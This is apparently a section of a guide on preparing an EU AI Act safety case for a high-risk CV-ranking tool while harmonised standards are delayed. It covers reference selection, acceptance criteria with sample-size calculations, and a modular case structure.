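The provider should check which version of the legal text it is reading. The Omnibus amended Article 43, on conformity assessment, but the European Commission's *Article 43* page still shows the earlier text below a warning. A safety case should therefore give the date of the legal text it relies on.

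#### Draft European standards

Drafts are the best available guide to what the cited standards will require, because the same committee is writing both. They are also the reference most likely to change. The drafts on risk management, logging and cybersecurity are far enough along to use, but the provider has little to work with on bias, data quality or human oversight.

A small company may be able to read a draft standard without buying it while the draft is open for public enquiry. National bodies such as DIN sell the drafts, but the Greek standards body has put the text of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* on its website for standards in development. The company should note the exact version it used, because it must keep its technical documentation for ten years and the draft may be hard to find later.

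#### International standards

International standards are stable, and many are already in use. AESIA names three as current technical references: ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management and ISO/IEC 24027 on bias. It also matches their sections to items in Annex IV. For example, ISO/IEC 42001's section on verification and validation supports the item on test procedures and reports, and its section on impact assessments supports the item on risks and limitations.

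Existing standards are more useful for organising the work than for showing that the result is good enough. AESIA warns that the standards it consulted are not a general recipe for complying with the Act. The European Commission says it asked for a new standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system the Act requires. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can show that a company manages its AI work in an orderly way, but it is little evidence of whether the ranking tool treats disabled applicants fairly.

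#### Common specifications

Common specifications would be the strongest substitute, because they give the same kind of presumption of conformity as a cited standard. According to the European Commission's *Article 41* page, the Commission may adopt them only if two conditions hold. First, the standardisation request must have failed in some way, for example because nobody accepted it, the standards missed the deadline or they did too little for fundamental rights. Second, the Commission must not have already cited a standard covering the same requirements, and must not expect to cite one "within a reasonable period".

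The missed deadline of August 2025 seems to satisfy the first condition. The second is easier to meet for bias, where there is no public date for a standard, than for risk management, where CEN and CENELEC expect to publish one in March 2027. Bias and data quality are likely candidates if the Commission uses this power before December 2027. It would have to consult an advisory forum, inform a committee on standards and put the text through a formal procedure with the member states, so providers should get some warning.

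Common specifications are also harder to depart from than harmonised standards, because a provider that does not follow them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. They are temporary, since the Commission must repeal the relevant parts once it cites a standard on the same requirements.

#### Commission guidelines

The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on how to apply the high-risk requirements, but the guidance available so far only helps companies decide whether a system is high-risk (European Commission, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, 2026). The Commission promises separate guidelines on the requirements later. The draft appeared on 19 May, after the Commission had missed a February deadline (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). The target for the final version is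 the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (*Draft high-risk guidelines*).

In December 2025, the Commission told member states that it planned guidelines to bridge the gap until the most delayed standards are ready. According to its slides in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), it aims to publish them "well ahead" of 2 December 2027. These guidelines would help the ranking tool's provider more than any others. The provider should look out for them but, given the Commission's record on deadlines, should not plan around them.

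Although guidelines do not give a presumption of conformity, the European Union's amending law requires member states to take them into account when setting penalties and other enforcement measures. A provider whose solution differs from the guidelines should be ready to explain why.

#### National guidance

The Spanish guides are already available, free, and more detailed than the Act. On human oversight, for example, AESIA recommends documenting the system's typical failures and their causes, giving examples of cases it gets wrong, and explaining automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output too readily. The provider of the ranking tool could put this in a leaflet for recruiters and test whether those who read it catch more bad rankings.

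The guides are not binding, even in Spain, and an authority in another country may take a different view. They also contain errors. AESIA matches ISO/IEC 23894 to point 4 of Annex IV, although risk management is in point 5, and its *Quality management system guideline* lists the draft quality management standard under the number of the draft risk management standard. A provider should check these references before copying them.

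The documentation guide, dated 10 December 2025, also predates the Omnibus. It tells companies to watch for a legally binding template for monitoring systems after sale, which the Omnibus has since replaced with a voluntary one. AESIA said it would update its guides once the Omnibus was approved, so a provider should look for a later version. Companies outside Spain may soon have a local source of advice too, because every member state must have at least one sandbox operating by 2 August 2027.

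#### A further option for cybersecurity

The provider of the ranking tool may be able to rely on a different law for cybersecurity. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act is deemed to meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The provider would first have to check whether the Cyber Resilience Act covers its tool.

The Cyber Resilience Act also shows how guidance and standards can develop side by side. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announced practical advice for manufacturers of all sizes. The Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that at least one supporting standard is also out. Neither the guidance nor the standard helps with bias, but a provider covered by both laws could use them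 for the cybersecurity part of its case.

### When a missing standard brings in a notified body

The provider of the ranking tool assesses its own product whether or not a standard exists, so a missing standard changes the argument but not the procedure. However, the Commission can extend outside assessment to recruitment tools and the other Annex III systems that providers now assess themselves. Before doing so, it would have to consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

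Biometric systems follow different rules. These include systems that identify people at a distance, sort them into categories or recognise their emotions. A provider that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications may choose between assessing its own system and going to a notified body. It loses that choice in any of these situations:

- No harmonised standard exists and no common specifications are available.
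- A harmonised standard exists, but the provider has applied only part of it or none of it.
- Common specifications exist, but the provider has not applied them.
- The Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, in which case the notified body is needed only for the restricted part.

Following half of a standard can give the provider of the ranking tool a presumption of conformity for that half, but it requires a biometric provider to use a notified body. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, that body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, then keeps the quality system under surveillance. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

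Missing standards can also affect AI in regulated products. Some EU product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment if it follows all the relevant harmonised standards for the product. If the product contains high-risk AI, it can do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Until these cover every requirement, the manufacturer needs an outside assessor even if it has followed every standard for the product itself.

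Companies in this position should contact a notified body early, because each body can assess only the types of AI system for which it has been designated. The Omnibus introduced a new list of codes for these types. The notified body will also be the first to read the safety case for a biometric system, so the provider can ask it which references it will accept before starting expensive tests.

### A trial self-certification

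*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes an assessment of a system that recognises emotions from faces, used in an art installation where a film changes according to the viewer's expression. Because there was no harmonised standard, the assessment used a substitute, the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue is a detailed questionnaire covering six areas, and Fraunhofer finished writing it before the Act was final.

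The researchers had to rebuild the system because its original software was no longer in development and they could not fix the faults an earlier assessment had found. They then assessed the rebuilt version, improved it and assessed it again. They covered only reliability and fairness, and left out other areas of similar risk for lack of time.

The first version of the model classified about 54% of faces correctly across four emotions. Closer testing showed a problem not visible in the accuracy figure. The model's average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, when random guessing would give 25%. The entropy of its predictions, which measures how evenly they were spread across the four emotions, was 1.38, just below the maximum of about 1.39. The training data also had no labels for gender, race or age, so nobody could check whether the system worked equally well for different groups.

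The researchers added data, labelled the images by demographic group with a software tool and built a larger model. The main results were:

| Measure | First version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Average confidence | About 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |
| Accuracy gap between women and men | Not measured | 3.56 percentage points |
| Largest accuracy gap between racial groups | Not measured | 7.85 percentage points |
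| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | Not measured | 45.61% |

They concluded that the improved version met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness. They accepted the poor result for older people because they could not find more training data and older people were not the installation's main audience. They wrote that in another setting, someone would have to fix this before certification.

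The trial is good evidence that a structured questionnaire can help developers find and fix faults, but weaker evidence that the finished system is reliable or fair. The researchers assessed their own work and did not explain why a gap of 7.85 points between racial groups was acceptable. They tested the improved model on a different mix of images, so part of the gain in accuracy may come from the new data. The model's average confidence is also about ten points higher than its accuracy. If both figures cover the same images, the model went from underconfident to overconfident, and the researchers counted this as an improvement in reliability.

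Autischer and colleagues say that the catalogue cannot replace a harmonised standard or the legal conformity assessment. This limit is especially important for the system they chose, which does emotion recognition. That is one of the biometric uses in Annex III, so a company selling such a system under the high-risk rules would need a notified body for as long as the standards and common specifications are missing, even if the system scored well on the catalogue. The Act also bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and no assessment can make a banned use legal.

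The lesson is more encouraging for the ranking tool's provider, which is allowed to assess itself. The trial's most valuable results, the demographic labels and the tests of confidence, would still be useful under a different standard.

### Acting early or waiting

Preparing before a rule or standard is final is often called anticipatory compliance. The strongest reason to do it is that the provider may have only three to five months between the citation of the main standards and the date when the requirements apply. Tests with applicants' data, a trial with recruiters and a new agreement with the supplier of the language model could easily take longer. The Omnibus requires the supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, and a small customer may need months to negotiate this with a large AI company.

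Early work can also reveal faults while they are still easy to fix. In the emotion recognition trial, the researchers had to rebuild a whole system because nobody could modify the old one. They also found that documentation was easier to produce during development than afterwards.

Some advisers recommend starting from the drafts. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, from the international law firm CMS, set out practical steps for building a quality management system from prEN 18286, while noting that details could still change. A company that started when the enquiry opened was almost a year ahead of one that waited for citation.

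The main argument for waiting is that it avoids rework. A company that organises its records around a draft may have to reorganise them when the draft changes. Laws change too. Companies that prepared for August 2026 learned only that summer that they had sixteen more months, and some of the guidance they had followed was already out of date. A large company can give the rework to a compliance team, but in a company of thirty people, it probably falls to an engineer who should be improving the product. Waiting also lets a small company learn from others' mistakes.

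The EU moved the deadline partly because late standards risked raising costs, but this doesn't show that an individual company saves money by doing nothing until the standards arrive.

How much rework to expect depends on the task. Suppose that preparing the ranking tool takes one engineer 150 working days. Of these, 110 go on the product itself, including tests, logs and the trial with recruiters, and 40 go on matching the results to the clauses of a standard. If the Commission cites the logging standard on 1 September 2027, as estimated above, the engineer has about 66 weekdays left. These figures are invented, apart from the 66 days, but they allow a comparison:

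| Plan | Work before citation | Work after citation | Ready by 2 December 2027? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the standards | None | 150 days | No |
| Do everything now, then redo half of the matching | 150 days | 20 days | Yes |
| Work on the product now and do the matching later | 110 days | 40 days | Yes |

Working on the product first avoids both the rush and the wasted effort. But this plan assumes that the provider's tests will satisfy the final standards. If the provider had to repeat a quarter of its product work, the total after citation would rise to about 68 days, and the provider would narrowly miss the deadline.

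The provider can reduce this risk by reading the drafts now for anything that affects how it designs tests or keeps records, since these are hard to change later. It can leave tables of clause numbers and other formal paperwork until the text is final. If all three drafts in enquiry cost about €173 each, like the one on risk management, the total would be roughly €520, probably less than the cost of a few days of the engineer's time.

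Waiting makes more sense when the provider would have to guess what a standard will require and the work has no other use. For example, a provider might wait to create a special reporting format for bias tests if the draft standard on bias is not yet public. Postponing the bias test itself makes little sense, because the provider needs to know whether its tool is unfair whatever the standard requires.

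### A rule for choosing a primary and a fallback reference

The provider should choose a primary reference and a fallback separately for each requirement, because the standards are at such different stages. It uses the primary reference to design its tests and records, and will use the fallback if the primary reference changes too much or never becomes final. The claim should always refer to the article of the Act, so that it does not depend on either reference.

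The rule is to take the first of these that exists:

1. A cited standard that covers the requirement.
2. Common specifications that cover it.
3. A draft European standard that has reached public enquiry.
4. Final Commission guidelines on the requirement.
5. A published international standard or national guide, whichever deals more directly with risks to people.

If a standard is missing, the provider normally falls back on the next available item on the list, and has to argue directly from the article if nothing else is available. Drafts come before guidelines because they are more likely to contain test methods and should resemble the text that will eventually give a presumption of conformity. If final guidelines contradict a draft, however, the provider should follow the guidelines on that point, because the Commission, which issues the guidelines, will also decide whether to cite the standard.

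Applied to the ranking tool in December 2026, the rule gives these choices:

| Requirement | Primary reference | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Article 17, with the simplified route for small companies |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | ISO/IEC 23894, applied to risks to people |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | AESIA's advice on records |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | The Cyber Resilience Act, if it covers the tool |
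| Bias | ISO/IEC 24027 | AESIA's advice on data |
| Human oversight | AESIA's advice on human oversight | Article 14 |

A biometric provider should add one step and ask its notified body to comment on the list before testing begins.

A fallback is useful only if the provider can switch to it without starting again. Before running a test, the provider should therefore check that the results would also support the claim under the fallback. For the 4,000 paired applications, the provider could record the result for every pair as well as the overall difference, so that it can calculate another measure of bias later. When prEN 18283 goes to public enquiry, it would become the primary reference on bias, with ISO/IEC 24027 as the fallback. The provider could then check the same results against the draft.

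## Setting acceptance criteria that no rule has set

A reference such as prEN 18228 helps the provider of the ranking tool organise its tests, but the provider still has to decide how good the results must be.

### Why the choice stays with the provider

Article 9(5), as given on the European Commission's page, requires both the remaining risk "associated with each hazard" and the system's overall remaining risk to be acceptable. Suppose the ranking tool loses 1.5% of qualified applicants because it misreads their CVs and another 1.5% because it scores them badly. Each fault would meet a 2% limit per fault, but together they would lose about 3% of qualified applicants. The provider therefore needs a criterion for the total as well as for each fault.

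The draft standard on risk management requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", according to its scope in the public preview from iTeh Standards. The table of contents lists a management policy for setting criteria, a process for setting and updating them, and a separate process for the overall risk. Annex C partly covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights, and Annex D covers objective evidence for criteria. Both annexes are informative, so they impose no requirements. The preview ends before all of these parts, so a provider needs the full draft to see how demanding the process is.

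The draft defines objective evidence as "data supporting the existence or verity of something". Data can show how often recruiters reject good applicants by mistake, but not how many such mistakes applicants should have to tolerate. A sensible reading is therefore that two people should be able to apply an objective criterion in the same way and check the facts behind it.

If the final text keeps this approach, a provider that follows it could gain a presumption that its *process* for setting criteria was adequate. The presumption would give much less support to the 2% figure itself, because the standard would contain no figure to compare it with.

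### What standards on accuracy and robustness are unlikely to settle

Work on the general accuracy and robustness standards is at an earlier stage. DIN now lists accuracy as its own project and gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both accuracy and robustness. The accuracy draft is "not specific to any particular sector", according to StandICT.eu, a website about European work on digital standards. It is therefore unlikely to contain an error rate for recruitment.

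Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four choices that determine whether a system counts as accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them and where to set the threshold. Each involves a value judgement. In their main example, an app that looks for skin cancer, a false alarm leads to an unnecessary examination, while a missed cancer can leave a patient without treatment. Plain accuracy counts the two errors equally. A developer can give missed cancers more weight, but any weight implies an exchange rate between a patient's death and a health service's efficiency, and some ethicists deny that such a rate exists.

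Some of the ranking tool's errors also do more harm than others. Shortlisting someone unsuitable wastes a few minutes of a recruiter's time, but leaving out someone suitable may mean that person misses out on a job. The provider should therefore set a separate limit for wrongful rejections instead of relying on one overall score.

Robustness, the ability to keep performing well when conditions change, raises a similar problem. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Act gives no parameters, metrics or thresholds for it. The paper argues that a developer must first specify which aspect of performance should stay stable, and against which changes. It compares two medical systems that use the same general type of neural network. Researchers tested one, which detects kidney cancer, against six kinds of deliberate attack on its images. The other, which detects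 signs of tuberculosis, was trained on chest X-rays from China and tested on X-rays from the United States. Passing one of these tests would be little evidence that a system could pass the other.

For the ranking tool, the relevant changes might include unusual layouts, spelling mistakes and keyword stuffing. A general standard could require the provider to test the tool against such changes, but it would be hard to specify in that standard how many more wrongful rejections are tolerable when a CV has two columns.

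Researchers differ on how much standards could do. Tamponi and colleagues want general standards to link to more detailed ones for each field, backed by a shared repository of tests that developers can help update. Galisai (2026) also favours layers, with general standards covering process and evidence and sectoral profiles setting thresholds. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues doubt that even standards for specific tasks will give explicit guidance on the value judgements. A recruitment profile could at least settle the test method, which would save small providers a lot of work. But none of the drafts being prepared for the Act is such a profile, so the provider cannot base its plans on one.

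### Ways to justify a criterion

A provider can start by comparing the tool with the process it replaces. If recruiters wrongly reject 5% of qualified applicants, the provider could aim for a lower rate. This assumes that someone has measured the recruiters' error rate and that the rate is acceptable. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show that whether to compare a system with an average person or the best one depends on the system's role. A system that replaces check-ups by dermatologists should outperform dermatologists, while one that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might not need to. They also note that a machine's decisions can be harder to contest than a person's, which is a reason to hold the machine to a higher standard.

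Showing that a tool does better than the old process is a poor defence if the old process was unfair. If recruiters wrongly reject 4% of qualified applicants without a disability and 12% of those with one, a tool with rates of 4% and 10% would be an improvement but would still put disabled applicants at a clear disadvantage. A widely used tool also repeats the same mistake at every employer that uses it, whereas an applicant whom one recruiter misjudges may do better with the next.

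The provider could instead compare its tool with similar systems already in use. This takes less work, and it fits the draft standard's instruction to consider the generally acknowledged state of the art, which the draft describes as accepted good practice rather than the latest research. But the comparison assumes that somebody accepted the earlier system for good reasons. That is doubtful for recruitment tools, because a product sold before December 2027 may never have had to meet the high-risk requirements. The comparison can also spread arbitrary numbers. Another developer could now cite the unexplained 7.85-point gap between racial groups in the emotion recognition trial as a precedent.

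A third method is to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable, stopping when a further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* links the Act's idea of acceptable remaining risk to this principle. The method is useful because the provider must keep looking for improvements even after meeting a numerical target. However, it assumes that costs and harms can be compared. It also sets a stopping point rather than a level of safety, so a company with an old system that is expensive to fix could stop at a higher risk than its competitors.

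It is uncertain whether the law lets providers weigh cost when deciding how far to reduce a risk. The Commission originally proposed that providers reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* criticised the proposal's approach as unworkable and supported amendments that would have added reasonableness and cost-benefit considerations. The final Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible" and does not mention cost. A provider that leaves a known bias in place because fixing it is expensive would be relying on a disputed reading of the law.

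Some approaches also count the benefits of the system. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) proposes estimating a risk from its likelihood and severity, then weighing it against the application's benefits. With the ranking tool, the employer gets most of the benefit through faster hiring, while rejected applicants bear the harm, so a large total benefit does not show that those applicants have been treated fairly.

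An absolute limit, such as 2%, is the easiest criterion to test, and some developers of frontier models also set thresholds for severe risks. But such a limit depends on people agreeing on what to count. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows how much depends on which event's probability a provider measures. An error rate of 2% sounds much safer when described as one qualified applicant's chance of wrongful rejection than when described as the outcome for 1,000 qualified applicants, where the provider should expect about 20 wrongful rejections and can be almost certain of at least one.

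Severity is harder still. One common formula multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here P(E) is the probability of a harmful event E, s(E) is its severity, and Σ means the sum over all such events. So a harm with a severity of 1,000 and a probability of 0.1% counts the same as a harm with a severity of 1 that is certain to happen. Gasiola and colleagues object that this can make a rare but extreme violation of rights look minor. The formula also needs a unit of severity, and the Commission concluded in its impact assessment for the Act that it could not put a monetary value on effects on fundamental rights. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking harms by how seriously they interfere with rights, and considering severity before probability.

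That order suits the ranking tool. Using a disability as a reason to reject someone should be unacceptable at any frequency the provider can detect, while a limited rate of accidental misreadings may be tolerable. Even with a limit for each group, the provider still needs a criterion for unfair differences between groups, because a cap of 2% would allow the tool to wrongly reject 0.1% of qualified men and 1.9% of qualified women.

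Consultation can help with questions that cannot be answered from data, such as which groups to test and which mistakes do the most harm. Article 9 already requires providers to consider whether a system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, and ETUC reports that the draft standard explicitly covers the needs of vulnerable people. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* calls for stakeholders to be more involved in these judgements and for regulators to provide guidance.

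The method assumes that the provider can find people who represent those affected. This is difficult with job applicants, who are scattered and often unknown until they apply. An employer's staff representatives speak for people who already have jobs. Participants also cannot give up other people's right to equal treatment. The company could still interview a few disability organisations and former applicants, record their objections and explain what it changed.

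None of these methods is sufficient alone, but the provider could combine them. It could first rule out the most serious harms, then set an absolute limit for the remaining errors and keep reducing them below that limit where it can. Measurements of recruiters would show whether the limit is realistic, and consultation would test the definitions it relies on.

### An illustrative criterion for the ranking tool

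The provider's test with paired applications, and its two-point limit, would not catch a tool that garbles both applications in a pair. A second criterion could cover this gap. All its figures are illustrative and do not come from the Act or any standard:

*In each group tested, the tool wrongly rejects at most 2% of qualified applicants, shown with 95% confidence.*

Each term needs a definition. An applicant is qualified if two recruiters who have not seen the ranking agree that the person meets the job's stated requirements. The tool wrongly rejects a qualified applicant if it leaves them off the shortlist while giving a place to someone unqualified. Leaving out a qualified applicant is therefore not an error when qualified applicants fill every place. The four groups are women and men, each with and without a disability.

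To see how many cases the test needs, let p be the true share of qualified applicants in a group whom the tool wrongly rejects. The chance that it handles one case correctly is 1 − p. If the cases are independent, the chance that it makes no mistakes in n cases is (1 − p)^n. The provider wants a tool at the limit of 2% to have at most a 5% chance of getting through without an error:

(1 − 0.02)^n ≤ 0.05

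n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3

The provider therefore needs 149 independent cases in each group, or 596 in total, with no errors. If the final standard set the limit at 1%, the same calculation would give 299 cases per group, because halving the permitted error rate roughly doubles the number of cases needed.

"95% confidence" means that a tool whose true error rate is 2% or more would pass the test at most one time in twenty, not that the tool makes the right decision for 95% of applicants.

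### What a few errors do to the sample size

Even a good tool will make some mistakes, so the provider should decide in advance how many it will allow. An exact calculation with the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of errors, produces these minimum sample sizes per group:

| Errors allowed | Cases needed for a 2% limit | Cases needed for a 1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 299 |
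| 1 | 236 | 473 |
| 2 | 313 | 628 |
| 3 | 386 | 773 |

The smallest test takes the least work, but a provider with a good tool could easily fail it. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5% in every group, a quarter of what the criterion allows, would have only a 47% chance of getting through 149 cases without an error. If the results for the four groups are independent, its chance of passing in all four is about 5%. With 386 cases per group and up to three errors allowed, its chance rises to 87% in one group and 57% in all four. This larger test needs 1,544 cases across the four groups. If two recruiters spend five minutes each on every case, that is about 257 hours of work, which is a lot for a company with thirty employees.

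The provider cannot start with the small test and extend it whenever an error appears, because each extension raises the chance that a tool at the 2% limit will pass. Suppose it plans 149 cases, finds one error and adds 87 more to reach the 236 in the table. If it accepts the tool when those extra cases contain no errors, a tool at the 2% limit has about a 7.5% chance of passing at either stage, instead of 5%. A provider that wants to test in stages needs a plan that allows for this from the start.

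Some groups will have too few cases to support the 2% limit. If the provider can find only 50 qualified women with disabilities and the tool makes no errors on them, the result supports a limit of about 5.8%. The provider can either collect more cases, perhaps with other customers, or make the weaker claim for that group. Combining the group with a larger one would hide the shortage of cases.

A larger sample also gives some protection against a stricter standard. If the provider tests 386 cases per group now and finds no errors, the results would already meet a 1% limit. If it finds one error, they would not, because meeting that limit with one error requires 473 cases per group.

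### Why the result may not apply to other applicants

The calculation assumes that the provider draws its cases at random from the people who will apply. If it collects 149 CVs from one employer in one month, it learns about applicants like those. The cases may also not be independent, because one badly written job description could cause the same mistake many times. Where possible, each case within a group should come from a different vacancy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe a similar problem with several photographs of the same patient, and say it can be better to divide the data by patient than by image.

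A small unfamiliar group can break the criterion. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects 1% of qualified applicants with ordinary CVs but 20% of those with scanned CVs. If scanned CVs make up a tenth of real applications, the overall rate is 2.9%. A test that used only ordinary CVs would give a rate of about 1%, which is within the limit, and adding thousands more ordinary CVs would not reveal the fault.

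A common remedy is stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen characteristics the same in the test as in the wider data. But each added characteristic requires more data, and developers who take shortcuts may match the share of women and the share of disabled people while including very few disabled women. The provider should therefore list the kinds of applicant it sampled and limit its claim to them. If the logistics firm starts recruiting in another country, it needs new cases even though the tool and the criterion are the same.

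### Choosing the criterion after seeing the results

The main way to abuse this freedom is to run the test first and then choose a criterion the tool has already met. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing methods or interpretations that make a system look less risky. In one example, a provider deliberately collects little data, observes no harm and concludes that the probability of harm is zero. The sample-size calculation shows that this conclusion is unjustified, because ten cases without an error support only an upper limit of about 26% on the error rate.

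Other tricks are harder to spot. Suppose the tool wrongly rejects ten of 386 qualified women with disabilities, or 2.6%, and nobody in the other three groups. The provider could raise the limit, or decide that some of the ten were not qualified. It could also merge all four groups, which would lower the error rate to about 0.6% and let the tool pass easily. Trying many measures also makes a bad tool more likely to pass. If a provider tries ten unrelated measures, and each has a 5% chance of passing a bad tool, the chance that at least one passes it is about 40%.

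To show that it set its criterion in advance, as Article 9 requires, the provider should write it down before testing, with a date and reasons. For the ranking tool, the record might look like this:

- Date and version: 11 January 2027, version 3, before anyone has run the test.
- Criterion: At most 2% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected in each of four named groups, with 95% confidence.
- Reasons: The measured performance of recruiters, the improvements the provider considered, and the views of the people it consulted.
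- Pass rule: No more than three errors in 386 cases per group, with no extra cases added later.
- If the tool fails: The provider corrects it and repeats the test with new cases.
- Approval: The managing director, who did not build the tool.

A date in the provider's files is weak proof that the limit was set before the test, since the provider can alter the files. Sending a copy to the logistics firm before the test would be an easy way to strengthen the proof. The provider should also record any pilot tests, because someone who already knows that the tool makes errors in 1.8% of cases can set a limit of 2% in advance and still be choosing it to fit the results.

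A provider can change a criterion after fixing it, and the draft standard provides for updates. If the provider finds a good reason to relax its limit after a test, it should keep the failed result on file, explain the change and test again with new cases. If the final standard sets a stricter limit, the provider can check the old results against it, because the provider did not choose that limit to suit the data. It needs to collect more cases only if the old results fall short.

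## Structuring the case so that it can move to the final standard

Over the next year, the provider of the ranking tool will probably have to replace most of the references in its safety case, each on a different date. If the case cites draft clauses throughout, the provider will have to reread the whole document for every replacement. It can avoid most of that work by keeping the safety argument separate from the record of which rules the case satisfies.

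### Separating the argument from the legal mapping

The safety argument should make claims only about the tool, the applicants and the recruiters. A separate mapping table then links each claim and its evidence to an article of the Act and to the standard or guide that the provider used. Loba and colleagues separate risk from conformance in a similar way in their structure for automated vehicles. In December 2026, part of the ranking tool's table might look like this:

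| Claim | Evidence | Article | Reference and version | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of gender or disability barely change an applicant's chances | Test with 4,000 pairs | 10(2)(f) and (g) | ISO/IEC 24027, 2021 edition | None |
| The tool rarely rejects qualified applicants wrongly | Test planned for January 2027 | 9(5) | prEN 18228, enquiry draft of May 2026 | None |
| Recruiters catch clearly wrong rankings | Trial with twelve recruiters | 14 | AESIA's advice, copy saved in December 2026 | None |
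| Staff set test limits before testing | Dated test plan | 17(1)(d) | EN 18286:2026 | Presumption of conformity, if Annex ZA lists the article |

When the Commission cites a new standard, the provider updates the table first. It changes the argument only if the standard reveals a flaw in it, such as an overlooked hazard or a limit that is too loose. The argument can still be weak even if the table is complete, because a clause number beside a claim is not evidence that the claim is true.

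The table also needs checking in both directions. Fabiano (2026), in *Qualified Cross-References as a Verification Method*, describes a database of links between the AI Act and related laws, fourteen instruments in all. Recording each link from one law's side and then reconstructing it from the other's exposed six wrong article references and three inaccurate descriptions of a link's legal character. The provider could similarly trace each article to the claims that support it, then work back from each claim to check that the article says what the table implies.

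Fabiano tested the method only on his own database, but official documents contain the same kind of mistake. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), at one point refers to the risk management draft as prEN 18288 instead of prEN 18228. It also refers to the conformity assessment draft by the data quality draft's number. A provider that copied these references would have mapped its evidence to the wrong documents.

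### Dividing the argument into modules

A module is a part of the safety case that can be changed without rewriting the rest. For the ranking tool, sensible modules would cover reading CVs, scoring applicants, oversight by recruiters, and monitoring after sale. Each module lists the guarantees it provides to the others and those it needs from them.

Suppose the reading module guarantees that at most 0.5% of qualified applicants miss the shortlist because their CVs are misread. The scoring module relies on that figure but doesn't depend on how the tool reads a CV. If the provider replaces the software that reads CVs, it has to show that the new software meets the same guarantee. The argument about scoring can then stay as it is.

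This works only if the guarantee covers everything that the other modules depend on. The new software might still misread 0.5% of CVs overall, but make most of its mistakes on CVs with career breaks, which are more common among people who have been ill. The guarantee would hold even though disabled applicants did worse than before. The provider should state the guarantee for each group and keep at least one end-to-end test of the whole tool.

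### Recording assumptions and versions

Every assumption should have an owner and a way to check it. For the supplier's language model, the record might look like this:

- Assumption: The language model is the version used in the tests.
- Claims that depend on it: All claims about reading CVs and scoring applicants.
- Check: Every Monday, the tool processes the same 200 stored CVs, and an engineer compares the results with those from the original test.
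- If the check fails: The provider stops relying on the affected claims until it has repeated the tests.

Comparing results is safer than relying on the supplier's version number, because a supplier might change the model without changing the number. Results may vary slightly from run to run, so the engineer needs to know how much variation is normal before treating a difference as a change in the model.

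References to standards need the same care, since a draft's number can be reassigned to a different subject. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 uses the number prEN 18229-2 for a future standard on accuracy and robustness, but by July 2026 the committee was using it for transparency. The title of prEN 18229-1 has also been shortened to "Logging" in CEN's *prEN 18229-1* (2026). A later reader who followed a note saying only "accuracy tested according to prEN 18229-2" would find a document on another subject.

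A version-stamped reference should give the draft's number, full title, date and stage, the clause cited, and a saved copy if the licence allows one. A link to a web page is not enough, because the page can mix versions. The iTeh Standards entry for EN 18286, for example, shows the final scope above sample text from the October 2025 draft.

### Deciding when to review the case

The draft of EN 18286 requires providers to review their quality management system at planned intervals and recommends that they consider new or revised harmonised standards during these reviews. A warning in Annex ZA, the table that matches clauses to legal requirements, suggests checking for changes more often. The presumption of conformity lasts only while the standard's reference remains on the list in the Official Journal, so providers have to look for withdrawals as well as new citations.

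A small company could check the list once a month and review the relevant part of its case whenever one of these things happens:

- A standard it uses enters public enquiry, or CEN and CENELEC publish it.
- The Commission cites, restricts or withdraws a standard.
- The supplier changes the language model, or the provider changes the tool.
- An employer wants to use the tool for another kind of job or in another country.
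- Monitoring, a complaint or an incident casts doubt on a claim.

The provider then carries out a change-impact analysis, tracing the change from the evidence and assumptions directly linked to it, to the claims they support, and then to any other modules that rely on those claims. For each item, it decides whether to keep the evidence, relabel it, recalculate the result from the same data or repeat the test. It should also record why it left any item unchanged, because a reviewer cannot otherwise see the reason for not repeating a test.

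The analysis depends on the links being complete. If nobody recorded that the recruiters' trial used rankings from the old language model, the provider will not find the trial when it traces the effects of changing the model. For a large change, someone who did not build the links should look through the whole list of evidence.

### Planning changes in advance

The provider can do part of this analysis before the tool goes on sale. The draft's clause on "pre-determined changes" covers changes that the provider tests and describes in advance. The technical documentation can include the expected effect on performance, the steps for making the change, the data and test limits, and the combined effect of several changes.

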